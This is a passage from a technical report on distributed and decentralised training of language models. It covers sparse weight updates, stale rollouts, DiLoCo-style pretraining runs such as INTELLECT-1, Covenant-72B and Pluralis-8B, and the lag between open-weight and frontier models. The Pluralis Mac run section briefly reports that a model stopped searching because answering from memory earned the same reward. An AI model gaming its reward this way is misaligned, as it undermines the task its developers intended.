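By this arithmetic, only weights smaller than about 0.0008 would usually change after a single update. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, 95 to 98 per cent of weights were larger than that. Many of the smaller ones stay the same too, because successive updates often cancel out. The small movements still add up in the trainer's 32-bit copy until the rounded value changes.

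PULSE sends each device the positions and new values of the weights that changed. The device overwrites the old values, which leaves it with exactly the same weights as a full download would. In a live test with anonymous contributors, PULSE reduced the download for a model with 7 billion weights from 14 GB to 108 MB. During training, accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 50 percentage points in both mathematics and programming. Some of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format, because the reward in mathematics covered formatting as well as correctness.

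*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports that about 99 per cent of weights stay the same. In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that 1 to 3 per cent change, including 1.85 per cent in a model with 72 billion weights. To measure how distance affects speed, they ran their system on rented data-centre GPUs in up to four regions, and it came within 9 per cent of the speed of an ideal single data centre. It produced 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens per dollar, because GPUs with ordinary network connections are cheaper to rent.

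PULSE's saving depends on the low learning rates of reinforcement learning. Miahi and Belilovsky found that rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made training unstable. Pretraining uses rates nearer 10⁻⁴, according to Ruan and colleagues. At that rate, one update could change weights of up to about 0.026, and most weights are smaller than that. PULSE would therefore save much less in pretraining.

### How old a rollout can be

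While a device downloads weights and writes its attempts, the trainer continues to update the model. The attempts then show what an older version would do, and the trainer has to correct for the difference. For each token, it calculates

ratio = probability under the current model ÷ probability under the model that wrote it

and multiplies the token's effect on the update by this ratio. If the two versions are similar, the ratio is close to 1. As they drift apart, some ratios become very large, and a few tokens can dominate the update. The standard method ignores some tokens whose ratio is outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, but sets no upper limit for tokens from bad attempts. Jaghouar and colleagues found that this gap was a major cause of instability in their larger models, and capped the ratio at 4.

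Small delays seem harmless. In a preliminary test by Jaghouar and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion weights learned as well from rollouts up to four steps old as from fresh ones. In *ECHO-2*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics, and training remained stable with rollouts up to six steps old but broke down at eleven. The limit will vary with the learning rate and the method, and a "step" can include different amounts of training in different systems.

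Song and colleagues also give a rule for how much inference a trainer needs. If the trainer releases new weights every n rounds, uses R attempts per round, takes time T for each round and needs time D to deliver the weights, then

attempts needed per minute = n × R ÷ (n × T − D)

INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 attempts per round. Training on them took 22 minutes, and delivering new weights took 14. If it released weights every round, the rule would require 4,096 ÷ (22 − 14) = 512 attempts per minute. Releasing them every four rounds would reduce that to 221, but the attempts would come from older weights. If the download were a hundred times smaller, 187 per minute would be enough even with a release every round. Smaller downloads therefore give the trainer attempts from newer weights and reduce the number of machines needed to generate them.

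### Fourteen Macs and one data-centre chip

In July 2026, Miahi reported a run at Pluralis that combined these techniques on consumer hardware. Fourteen Macs in Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto made all the attempts, while one B200, an Nvidia data-centre chip, did the training. The model was LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion weights. It had to answer biomedical questions, searching 16 million research-paper abstracts when necessary.

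The trainer released a new version about every ten minutes, after four updates. The Macs stored the weights at 8 bits, so a full copy took up 9 GB and would have taken the whole ten minutes to download at 100 Mbps. With PULSE, the median download was 82 MB, or about seven seconds. Rounding to 8 bits hides even more of the changes than rounding to 16, and a typical version changed only 0.55 per cent of the weights. The Macs and the trainer exchanged everything through ordinary cloud storage. Every twentieth version was available as a full copy, so a new Mac could download the latest one and apply the changes made since. One Mac that joined this way was ready in 124 seconds.

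Miahi deliberately ran the Macs below their maximum speed. On an M4 Pro, 64 simultaneous attempts took about eight minutes and 128 took sixteen. The larger batch produced more tokens per second but no more finished attempts per hour, and its attempts were older when they arrived. His own laptop, with 18 GB of memory, could handle only eight attempts at a time while he was using it and crashed at sixteen.

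The trainer rejected rollouts that were more than three versions old. A typical rollout was two versions (about eight updates) old when the trainer used it. Less than half of that delay came from the Macs and their connections. The rest came from finished rollouts waiting at the trainer, which used each group up to three times. Reused groups made up about half of every training batch.

The Macs and the B200 also calculated slightly different probabilities from the same weights because they used different chips, software and rounding. These differed by more than 0.2 for 0.08 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.03 per cent when both programs ran on one B200. The trainer ignored such a token if learning from it would have widened the difference.

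On questions it had not seen in training, the model's accuracy in one attempt rose from 29 to 63 per cent. The share of these questions that it answered correctly at least once in eight attempts rose from 60 to 83 per cent. One attempt after training was slightly better than eight attempts before training, even with a perfect verifier to choose among the eight. This improvement is in the weights, so later users get it without extra inference.

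The task was narrow, however, and much of the improvement probably came from learning to search. The model used search on 22 per cent of the test questions at first and 83 per cent by the end. In an earlier run it had stopped searching almost entirely, because answering from memory earned the same reward in fewer steps. Miahi fixed this by ensuring that three quarters of the training questions required a search. The scoring was also lenient, since an answer counted as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it. By the end, accuracy was rising by only about half a point every ten versions.

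Miahi concludes that the slow connections had no noticeable effect. The evidence on speed is good, because the trainer usually waited less than two seconds between updates that took about 140 seconds each. The effect on learning is less certain, because Pluralis, which promotes decentralised training, reports no matching run with data-centre rollouts. It also doesn't say how many extra B200s could have replaced the 14 Macs, which a company choosing between the two would need to know.

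### Scaling up from one chip

Miahi names three remaining limits: every Mac must hold the whole model, the trainer must be in a single cluster, and any participant can copy the weights.

Fourteen Macs were enough to keep one B200 busy. By simple extrapolation, a cluster of 100,000 B200s used only for training would need 1.4 million Macs. If each Mac downloaded 82 MB every ten minutes, the total would be 115 terabytes per release, or about 1.5 terabits per second. Many storage sites could share that load.

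The ratio is unlikely to hold at that scale, since it depends on the model, the length of the attempts and the speed of the Macs. The trainer would also have to learn something useful from many more attempts. Pluralis used 256 per update, so 100,000 chips working the same way on one model would use 25.6 million. None of these experiments suggests that such a large batch would help in proportion to its size.

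Memory is a harder limit. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model with 1.04 trillion weights from the maker of the code editor Cursor. At 8 bits per weight, it would need about 1,040 GB of memory, over a hundred times as much as Pluralis's model. Home computers could split such a model between them, but in the earlier example of ten homes, writing 10,000 tokens took nearly an hour and a half. At Pluralis's pace, the trainer would release eight new versions in that time, well over its limit of three.

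Cursor's developers spread the rollouts for Composer 2 over data centres in the United States and Europe. After each training step, they send out only the changes to the weights, which compress to a few gigabytes even for a model of this size. Each data centre downloads the changes from cloud storage, so it needs no direct connection to the trainer. Composer 2 scored 61.3 per cent on the company's own programming benchmark, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model it started from. Both further pretraining and reinforcement learning contributed to that gain.

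A large developer can therefore use the same techniques on faster hardware that it trusts, and with models too large for any home computer. Scattered consumer devices help it only if they are cheaper or add computing power that it couldn't get otherwise.

Researchers are also trying to distribute the training itself. Miahi and Belilovsky tested a second version of PULSE with four trainers, each of which makes several updates alone before they exchange results. For a model with 7 billion weights, the data sent by each trainer fell from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB per exchange, and the model learned about as well. Uploading 1.77 GB would take about four minutes on a 60 Mbps home connection. But the trainers were data-centre GPUs connected inside one server, so the test measured learning and the amount of data rather than performance over the internet.

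*Sharing is Caring* (2025), from the Gensyn AI Team, uses no central trainer. Each participant trains their own model and shares its attempts with the others, who can also learn from them. Gensyn tried this on thousands of volunteers' machines with different hardware and models. The machines don't have to wait for one another or use the same model, but the method produces many separately trained models, each no larger than its owner's machine can train.

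### Producing training data in advance

Scattered devices can also generate training data before training starts. The model that generates the data doesn't change, so the devices download its weights only once and the data can't become stale. This makes the job even easier to distribute than reinforcement learning.

Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) describes the largest of these experiments. In three days, contributors with 1,253 GPUs produced four million answers with step-by-step reasoning, on tasks that included mathematics, programming and puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 answered the harder tasks so that developers could train smaller models to imitate it. Three smaller models attempted every task with a checkable answer, and their success rates gave a measure of each task's difficulty. Developers can use those rates to choose tasks for reinforcement learning that are neither too easy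 nor too hard.

The choice of tasks can greatly affect how much a model improves in training. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on an unfiltered set of mathematics problems, its rewards hardly improved. They improved considerably once the team removed problems the model solved in more than half of its attempts or in fewer than one in eight. Finding those problems takes only inference, so scattered devices can do it.

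But SYNTHETIC-2 ran mostly on servers rather than home computers. Of the 1,253 GPUs, 736 were H100s or H200s in servers of eight. These are much faster than gaming cards, so they probably did an even larger share of the work. Prime Intellect configured DeepSeek-R1 to run on either one server with eight H200s or two servers with eight A100s or H100s each. Gaming cards were better suited to the smaller models, which had between 4 and 32 billion weights.

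Prime Intellect published the data without reporting the results of training a model on it. The project shows that a scattered network can produce such data quickly, but not how much the data helps. Imitating DeepSeek-R1 can bring a smaller model closer to DeepSeek-R1's level, but is less likely to push it past the frontier, because the owner of a stronger closed model can use that model to generate better examples in its own data centres.

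### Learning from everyday use

People's ordinary use of a model also produces rollouts, without requiring extra inference. These are hard to score because most requests have no known right answer. Cursor scores them using its customers' reactions because, it says, a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well, but not the programmer. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, an educational website, Cursor described the method in March 2026, and the reward depends on signs such as whether a user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied reply. The company collects billions of tokens from these interactions and can release an improved version as often as every five hours.

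A model that runs on people's own devices could supply the same kind of data. A phone could report that its owner deleted a sentence the model suggested, and a laptop could report that a program failed after the model changed it. For reinforcement learning, the device would also have to send the prompt, the answer and which version of the model wrote the answer.

But a company that runs the model on its own servers already has all of these, so local inference gives a developer no general advantage in collecting this data. The company doesn't have to wait for uploads from devices that may be switched off, and it can move every user to a new version at once, so that new rollouts come from the latest model. An app can report what the user did next whether the model runs on the device or on a server. Cursor's editor, for instance, runs on the programmer's computer while the model runs in a data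 centre.

The exception is data that people are unwilling to share. Federated learning trains on such data without moving it off their devices. A server sends the current weights to many devices, each device trains them on its owner's data, and the server averages the resulting changes.

Federated learning requires devices to train the model as well as run it, which takes far more memory. With Adam, a device typically stores four 32-bit numbers for each weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. For Pluralis's model, that would be about 133 GB, compared with the 9 GB that the Macs needed for the weights. Each device would also have to upload its changes, which at 32 bits per weight come to 33 GB and would take over an hour at 60 Mbps. Training only a small set of added weights would reduce both the memory and the upload. Federated learning is therefore more practical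 for small models, such as those that predict the next word on a phone keyboard, than for large language models.

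## Training experiments across long distances

Federated learning is impractical for large language models on phones, but it works much better when each participant has a powerful server. Several groups have used versions of it to pretrain models over ordinary internet connections, which are too slow for every machine to receive all the others' updates after every step.

### Many local steps, then one shared update

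The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. In DiLoCo, a node is a group of closely linked chips that together hold a full copy of the model. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set out the procedure:

1. All nodes start with the same weights, and each gets its own share of the training text.
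2. Each node trains by itself for a fixed number of steps, typically between 30 and 500.
3. Each node calculates how far every weight has moved since the start of the round.
4. The nodes average these movements.
5. They apply the average to the weights from the start of the round, and all continue from the result.

Step 5 uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. Changes that point in the same direction over successive rounds therefore build up, while changes in opposite directions cancel out.

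If the nodes exchange data every 100 steps instead of every step, they send a hundredth as much. The copies of the model drift apart during the local steps, so the result differs from that of ordinary training.

Charles and colleagues simulated the connection speed that DeepSeek-V3 would need for the chips to spend a given share of their time computing:

| Steps between exchanges | Computing half the time | Computing 95% of the time |
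|---|---|---|
| 1 | 324 Gbps | 687 Gbps |
| 10 | 49 Gbps | 391 Gbps |
| 100 | 4.3 Gbps | 72 Gbps |
| 300 | 1.7 Gbps | 28 Gbps |

A good office connection could reach the lowest of these speeds. A 60 Mbps home upload is nearly 30 times too slow even for that, so home users would also have to send less data in each exchange.

### Shrinking and hiding the exchange

Quantisation means sending each number with fewer bits. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Prime Intellect cut each 32-bit change in a weight to 8 bits by rounding it to one of 256 values. The nodes still added the numbers at full precision, so rounding errors didn't build up in the sum. Sending a quarter of the data every 100 steps reduced the total 400-fold compared with sending 32-bit numbers at every step.

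Sparsification means sending only some of the numbers. SparseLoCo, the method behind a later model called Covenant-72B, divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest movements in each block. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position:

- Full block: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits
- Compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits
- Reduction: 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146 times

The node saves whatever it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round's movements. A small change that keeps recurring therefore accumulates until it is large enough to be among the 64. Covenant-72B's nodes exchanged data every 30 steps, so the total reduction was about 4,400-fold.

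With the same settings, a home computer could upload one update for DeepSeek-V3 in 41 minutes and all its updates for the training run in about seven months, compared with 5,000 years for ordinary data parallelism. These figures assume that the computer could hold and train the model, which no home computer can.

Finally, nodes can keep training while the data travels. Streaming DiLoCo divides the weights into fragments and exchanges one fragment at a time, so the connection carries small, frequent transfers instead of a large burst every hundred steps. A node sends a fragment, trains for another step or two, and applies the result when it arrives. Epoch AI estimates that DiLoCo, streaming and rounding to 4 bits together reduce bandwidth requirements about 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

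### The penalty for training separately

Charles and colleagues measured how separation affects loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They trained models of many sizes with ordinary training and with separated training that had exchanges every 30 steps. The table gives the change in loss compared with ordinary training on the same number of tokens, so lower numbers are better.

| Weights | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
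|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The larger models performed slightly better when trained on two nodes than with ordinary training. Charles and colleagues found the same with a single node, so the gain comes from the extra momentum step rather than from splitting the training across nodes.

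From these results, Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight costs about as much as losing a factor of 1.5 in computing power. If every further eightfold increase cost the same again, the penalty for 10,000 nodes would be:

- Number of eightfold increases: ln 10,000 ÷ ln 8 ≈ 4.43
- Total penalty: 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

Ten thousand nodes would then achieve about as much as 1,700 in one place.

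This is a long way to extrapolate from eight nodes. Charles and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results, in which loss is proportional to

(number of weights)^−0.0985 × (number of nodes)^0.0116

By this formula, a model trained on eight nodes needs 1.28 times as many weights to reach the same loss. Their models trained on 20 tokens per weight, so it also needs 1.28 times as many tokens, and about 1.6 times as much computing in total. That is close to Epoch AI's figure, but for 10,000 nodes the formula gives almost 9 times as much computing.

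The penalty may be smaller for large models. In ordinary training, doubling the computing power lowered the loss by about 3 per cent, so the gap at eight nodes is equivalent to a factor of about 2.2 in computing power for the smallest model but only 1.25 for the one with 2.4 billion weights. It is unclear whether this trend continues, because with four nodes the gap was no smaller at 10 billion weights than at 2.4 billion. However, Charles and colleagues had to predict the best settings for the largest models instead of searching for them.

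### Three runs over the internet

Three organisations have published detailed reports of pretraining with outside contributors. Jaghouar and colleagues describe INTELLECT-1. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run by Covenant AI, and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which relied mostly on gaming and workstation cards.

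| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October–November 2024 | Report in March 2026 | May–June 2026 |
| Weights | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| Computing | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP |
| Contributors in total | 30 | At least 70 | 330 machines |
| Contributing at once | Up to 14 servers | 17 servers on average | About 60 machines |
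| Typical contribution | Eight H100s | Eight B200s | One graphics card |

The estimate of Covenant-72B's training compute uses the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. It is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

### INTELLECT-1

INTELLECT-1's nodes trained independently for 38 minutes at a time between exchanges of data. When all the nodes were in the United States, an exchange took a median of 103 seconds, so the chips were computing 96 per cent of the time. With nodes in Europe and Asia as well, an exchange took nearly eight minutes, and computing time fell to 83 per cent. The connections were also erratic, so Prime Intellect's software continually measured their speeds to find the best order for passing data around the ring of nodes.

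Servers could join and leave during the run, but when four of twelve disappeared at once, Prime Intellect went back to a saved copy of the model.

INTELLECT-1 was roughly comparable to models that Meta released in early 2023. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 37.5 per cent. LLaMA-7B, which also trained on a trillion tokens, scored 35.1, and LLaMA-13B scored 46.9. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, INTELLECT-1 scored 72 per cent, below both LLaMA models. The models trained on different texts, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of training across long distances. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 as about equal to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period trained with a similar amount of computing.

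### Covenant-72B

Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest pretraining run of its kind so far. Anyone with suitable hardware could take part, and a blockchain called Bittensor handled the coordination and rewards.

Accepting updates from strangers is riskier than accepting rollouts, since a bad update changes the model's weights directly. A program called a validator tested a sample of the updates in each round by measuring the model's loss on a small amount of text before and after applying them. It compared the improvement on text the participant was supposed to have used with the improvement on other text. If the loss improved more on the other text, the participant got a negative score, because it had probably copied someone else's work. The system also scaled every update to a similar size so that no single one could dominate. On average, 24 participants submitted an update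 in each round, and the validator accepted 17.

The resulting model scored much higher than earlier internet-trained models and close to two centrally trained models of similar size. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly without worked examples in the prompt. K2 comes from LLM360, an open research project, and LLaMA-2-70B is a Meta model from 2023.

| Test | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion weights) | LLaMA-2-70B |
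|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 63.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B used a little over half as many training tokens as LLaMA-2-70B, so on paper it was more efficient. But its training text was also newer and more carefully filtered, and a final phase added instructions, code and mathematics. Lidin and colleagues attribute most of the differences to the data and training recipes. They also tested Consilience 40B, another model trained over the internet. It had four times as many weights as INTELLECT-1 but scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers, so spreading the work over many machines doesn't guarantee a good model, even with plenty of computing.

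Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. They give the connection speeds as at most 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads, which is too slow to finish the communication in 70 seconds. With 146-fold compression, one update is about 2 GB, which takes 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mbps. Downloading 19 other updates at 500 Mbps would take another ten minutes. The chips would then have been busy less than two thirds of the time, so the real connections were probably faster.

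Those downloads also limit how many participants can join. Every server fetches every accepted update, so the amount each server downloads grows with the number of participants. With more than about 146 participants, each server would have to download more data per round than one uncompressed update contains. A network of thousands would need to combine updates before they reach each server.

Covenant-72B was also out of reach for home computers because each participant had to hold the whole model. Training with Adam takes 16 bytes per weight, so 72 billion weights need about 1,150 GB of memory, as much as 36 RTX 5090s have. The run had many owners in many places, but each participant needed at least eight B200 data-centre chips.

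### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis avoided this memory limit by combining data parallelism with pipeline parallelism. It divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages, and each machine held only one stage. In principle, enough people with modest graphics cards can train a model of any size this way.

The difficulty is the traffic between stages. For a text of 4,096 tokens, each stage normally passes on 5,120 numbers per token, or 671 million bits. That takes more than three seconds at 200 Mbps, and the backward pass sends the same amount in the other direction. Pluralis built the model so that a layer can change those 5,120 numbers only along about 51 fixed directions. A machine therefore needs to send only about 51 numbers per token, from which the next machine can reconstruct all 5,120 exactly. However, this restriction limits what the layers can learn. Without it, the same design would have about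 12 billion weights instead of 8.6 billion.

Several machines ran each stage at once, and their copies of its weights had to stay similar. Every 20 steps, the machines averaged 5 per cent of the weights in the background, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps. A machine might train for several more steps before an average arrived. To keep that progress, it added the difference between the average and its own earlier weights to its current weights.

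The run coped well with machines coming and going. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days. When many left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered without a restart.

The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Per unit of theoretical computing power, that is 63 per cent of what a cluster of H100s achieves with a similar model. The participating cards had a combined theoretical speed of about 40,000 trillion operations per second, so at that efficiency the network was about as fast as 25 H100s, or three or four data-centre servers.

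The comparison of model quality is incomplete. Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model centrally and found that its loss was only slightly lower than the public run's, but they stopped it after 27,000 steps, less than half the length of the public run. Because the reference model used the same restricted layers and partial averaging, the gap between the two reflects the effect of unreliable machines and connections but not of the compression itself. Pluralis ended the public run after 60,000 steps, although it had planned the learning rate for 154,900, so the model could probably have reached a lower loss than its final 2.41.

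Pluralis-8B also depended on its organiser more than the number of contributors suggests. Pluralis ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, which supplied 30 per cent of the computing power, and had four machines in each of the other stages. It could therefore have assembled the whole model, which no outside contributor could do.

The contributors were not typical home users either. A machine needed at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a 200 Mbps connection. The median contributor had 504 GB of ordinary memory, which suggests that many of the machines were rented servers or professional workstations. Demand for places was still high. Pluralis admitted at most about 60 machines at a time, and people applied from 612 internet addresses, two thirds of which never got a place.

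Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models would suit this approach better. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data passed between stages but quadruples the arithmetic, which leaves more time to send each result. The advantage shrinks if the larger model needs more stages, because every batch then makes more trips across the internet. Avraham and colleagues haven't yet tested this on models with more than 8.6 billion weights.

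### Twenty-four Macs in one office

Computers in the same building have much faster connections, even without special equipment. *MCCL* (Sasso, Fiegel and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test at Skywalker Sound, a film-sound company with more than 200 Mac Studios on a 10 Gbps office network. Audio editors use them by day, and the company estimates that at least 100 are idle for 12 hours each night.

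The test used 24 of the Macs and ordinary data parallelism, with an exchange after every step. Because the backward pass starts with the last layer, the Macs could average the later layers while their GPUs were still working on the earlier ones. About 94 per cent of the communication time overlapped with computation in this way. A step took 1.29 seconds on one Mac and 55 milliseconds more on 24, which is a scaling efficiency of 95.9 per cent.

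The model was an image classifier with 113.5 million weights, about one six-thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3. Its gradients came to 454 MB per step. In the experiment, the computers exchanged gradients while they computed, and a step took little more than a second. On a 60 Mbps home upload, each exchange would take nearly two minutes. The result therefore supports training small models on idle office computers, but has little bearing on computers in separate homes.

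The individual machines were also slow, despite the high scaling efficiency. About 5.5 Macs matched one A100, a GPU from 2020, so all 24 together did the work of about four. The ratio would probably be worse for language models, which usually train with 16-bit numbers. An A100 gains more speed from these than a Mac's GPU, which gains little.

The arrangement still makes sense for Skywalker Sound because it already owns the Macs. Sasso and colleagues estimate that 100 of them, working every night, would replace about $200,000 of rented computing a year, before accounting for electricity and interruptions. The software can't yet handle editors reclaiming their machines. If one Mac drops out, the whole job stops and has to restart from its last saved copy.

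### Large companies linking their own sites

The largest AI companies are also spreading training over several buildings, with much better hardware and connections. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Both used data parallelism. Microsoft's link between Atlanta and Wisconsin is also meant for training across sites.

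Google DeepMind has also continued to develop DiLoCo. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, April 2026) presents a version in which the nodes no longer wait for one another. Each node trains continuously and sends fragments of its weights to a central program, which waits briefly for slower nodes if there is time, combines the fragments that have arrived, and sends the result back. Nodes that have processed more text since the last exchange have more influence on the result. If a node fails, the others keep training, and it catches up when it returns.

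The main purpose of dividing a training cluster into nodes is reliability. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In simulations at this scale, ordinary training that could drop faulty chips did useful work 58 per cent of the time. Dividing the cluster into eight nodes raised the share to 88 per cent.

To check that this didn't harm the model, Douillard and colleagues trained models with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens under the same simulated failures. The average score on text tests was 69.7 per cent with ordinary training and 69.8 with the new method, and on image tests it was 59.4 and 58.6. Without failures, the two methods also performed about equally well at 9 billion weights, the largest size tested. The failures were simulated on a cluster of roughly a thousand real chips, so the results are better evidence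 about learning than about running a million chips.

The method also lets a company use spare chips for a few hours at a time. In one experiment, four nodes ran throughout and up to twelve more joined part of the time. Training took 62 per cent as long, with no clear loss of quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes a test over real distances that trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. The links ran at only 2 to 5 Gbps, and the model matched one trained in a single data centre.

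Together with the internet runs, this evidence shows that a large model does not have to be trained in one building. Engineers have trained models with up to 72 billion weights across separate sites, and the largest companies are designing their newest data centres to work together. Nobody has publicly shown a frontier model trained over ordinary internet connections, but the experiments show no distance at which training stops working.

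Long-distance training experiments don't refute the claim that well-linked chips under one owner are more efficient. That owner can also either pay for more bandwidth or accept the losses from using less. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design for 23 sites strongly favors paying for bandwidth, since the network would cost $410 million and the chips and buildings $240 billion. The network's 4,800 km of fibre would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

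Exchanging updates every 100 steps would reduce average traffic to less than a third of MAREA's capacity. But if the penalty grew with the number of nodes, as Epoch AI assumes, 23 nodes would need about 1.8 times as much computing for the same result, wasting almost half of the $240 billion. Even a 1 per cent loss would cost $2.4 billion, nearly six times the price of the network. A company at this scale would therefore buy the fibre and use low-communication training mainly where it prevents larger losses from failures.

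## Public data on models that run on home hardware

Almost every model that people run at home was trained in a data centre. Public test scores show how good these models are. The usual measure is the capability lag, the time between a frontier model first reaching a score and a model that runs at home matching it.

### One gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag for a single top gaming GPU. It first calculated the largest model that fits on the card with weights compressed to 4 bits. For an RTX 5090, in binary gigabytes (about 7 per cent larger than ordinary ones):

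- Memory: 29.8
- Data on earlier tokens, for a text of 8,000 tokens: 6.6
- Software: about 2
- Left for weights: about 21, enough for roughly 40 billion weights at 0.54 bytes each

Epoch AI then fitted one straight line to the scores of the best models within the limit over time, and another to the scores of frontier models. It measured the average distance between the two lines in months.

| Measure | Average lag |
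|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite of several tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam questions) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LMArena (users vote for the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

The three shorter lags aren't independent, because the index includes the other two tests. All three measures use fixed questions, and Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks. LMArena's voters ask their own questions, which may be why the lag is longest there.

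The memory calculation also tends to overstate how large a model will fit. A reasoning model can write 20,000 tokens for one answer, and the data stored for those tokens would take up 15 gigabytes instead of 6.6. That leaves room for only about 25 billion weights, and several of the best models in the sample have more. Newer designs do store this data more compactly.

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, still had the August 2025 estimate as the latest for consumer hardware. But the scores Epoch AI has published up to August 2026 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale, allow a rough update. The table compares models that need different amounts of memory.

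| Hardware | Open-weight model | ECI | First frontier model above it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 32 GB gaming card | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, April 2026 | 145.0 | o3, April 2025 | 12 months |
| Laptop with 128 GB | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, July 2026 | 154.4 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 8 months |
| Data-centre servers | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

The laptop figure assumes that DeepSeek's July update is the same size as the April version and loses little performance when compressed to fit. Kimi K3 is far too large for any home computer. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights, which at 4 bits each would fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090s.

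The 12-month figure is uncertain because the 90 per cent interval for the Qwen model's score, 142.1 to 148.1, corresponds to a lag of 8 to 16 months. A slightly better model of similar size, Qwen3.6 27B, came out eight days later but has no ECI score, so the true lag was probably a little shorter.

It is also hard to tell whether the lag has changed. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, it was 8 months behind o1, the first frontier model with a higher score. But it scored only 0.2 points higher than o1-mini, which was already 11 months old. A difference that small can change the lag by three months, so the rise to 12 months is weak evidence that the lag has grown.

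Osman (2026) predicts in *The Desktop Frontier* that one RTX 5090 will run a model as good as GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model from June 2026, in roughly 18 months. That would be December 2027 at the earliest, about two years after closed models passed GLM-5.2's ECI score. Osman is in the local-AI business, but this forecast is more cautious than assuming the 12-month lag will continue, which would put the date around the end of 2026.

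### Open-weight models of any size

The lag is shorter for open-weight models in general, because they include models that only a data centre can run. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that it had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023 (90 per cent interval 1.1 to 5.3). The gap sometimes closed, as when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

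In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since the start of that year. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the most recent date when the frontier was not significantly better.

The best open-weight model on 1 May 2026 was Kimi K2.6, with 151.0 points. Google had passed that score on 18 November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1, so open-weight models lagged the frontier by 5.4 months. But the 2.1-point difference could be chance. If that difference is ignored, the frontier first pulled ahead with GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December, and the lag was 4.6 months. Over the whole period, requiring a strictly higher score raises Epoch AI's average lag from four months to six.

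The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because the later figure lies within the uncertainty of the earlier one, covers only five months, and comes from a slightly different method. Both figures may be too low, because AI companies don't always release their best closed models, and a model that nobody outside the company can test has no ECI score.

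### The choice of test

The lag depends heavily on the test, even for one model. Several groups have measured GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and AISI ran cybersecurity tests. The last row uses the ECI scores.

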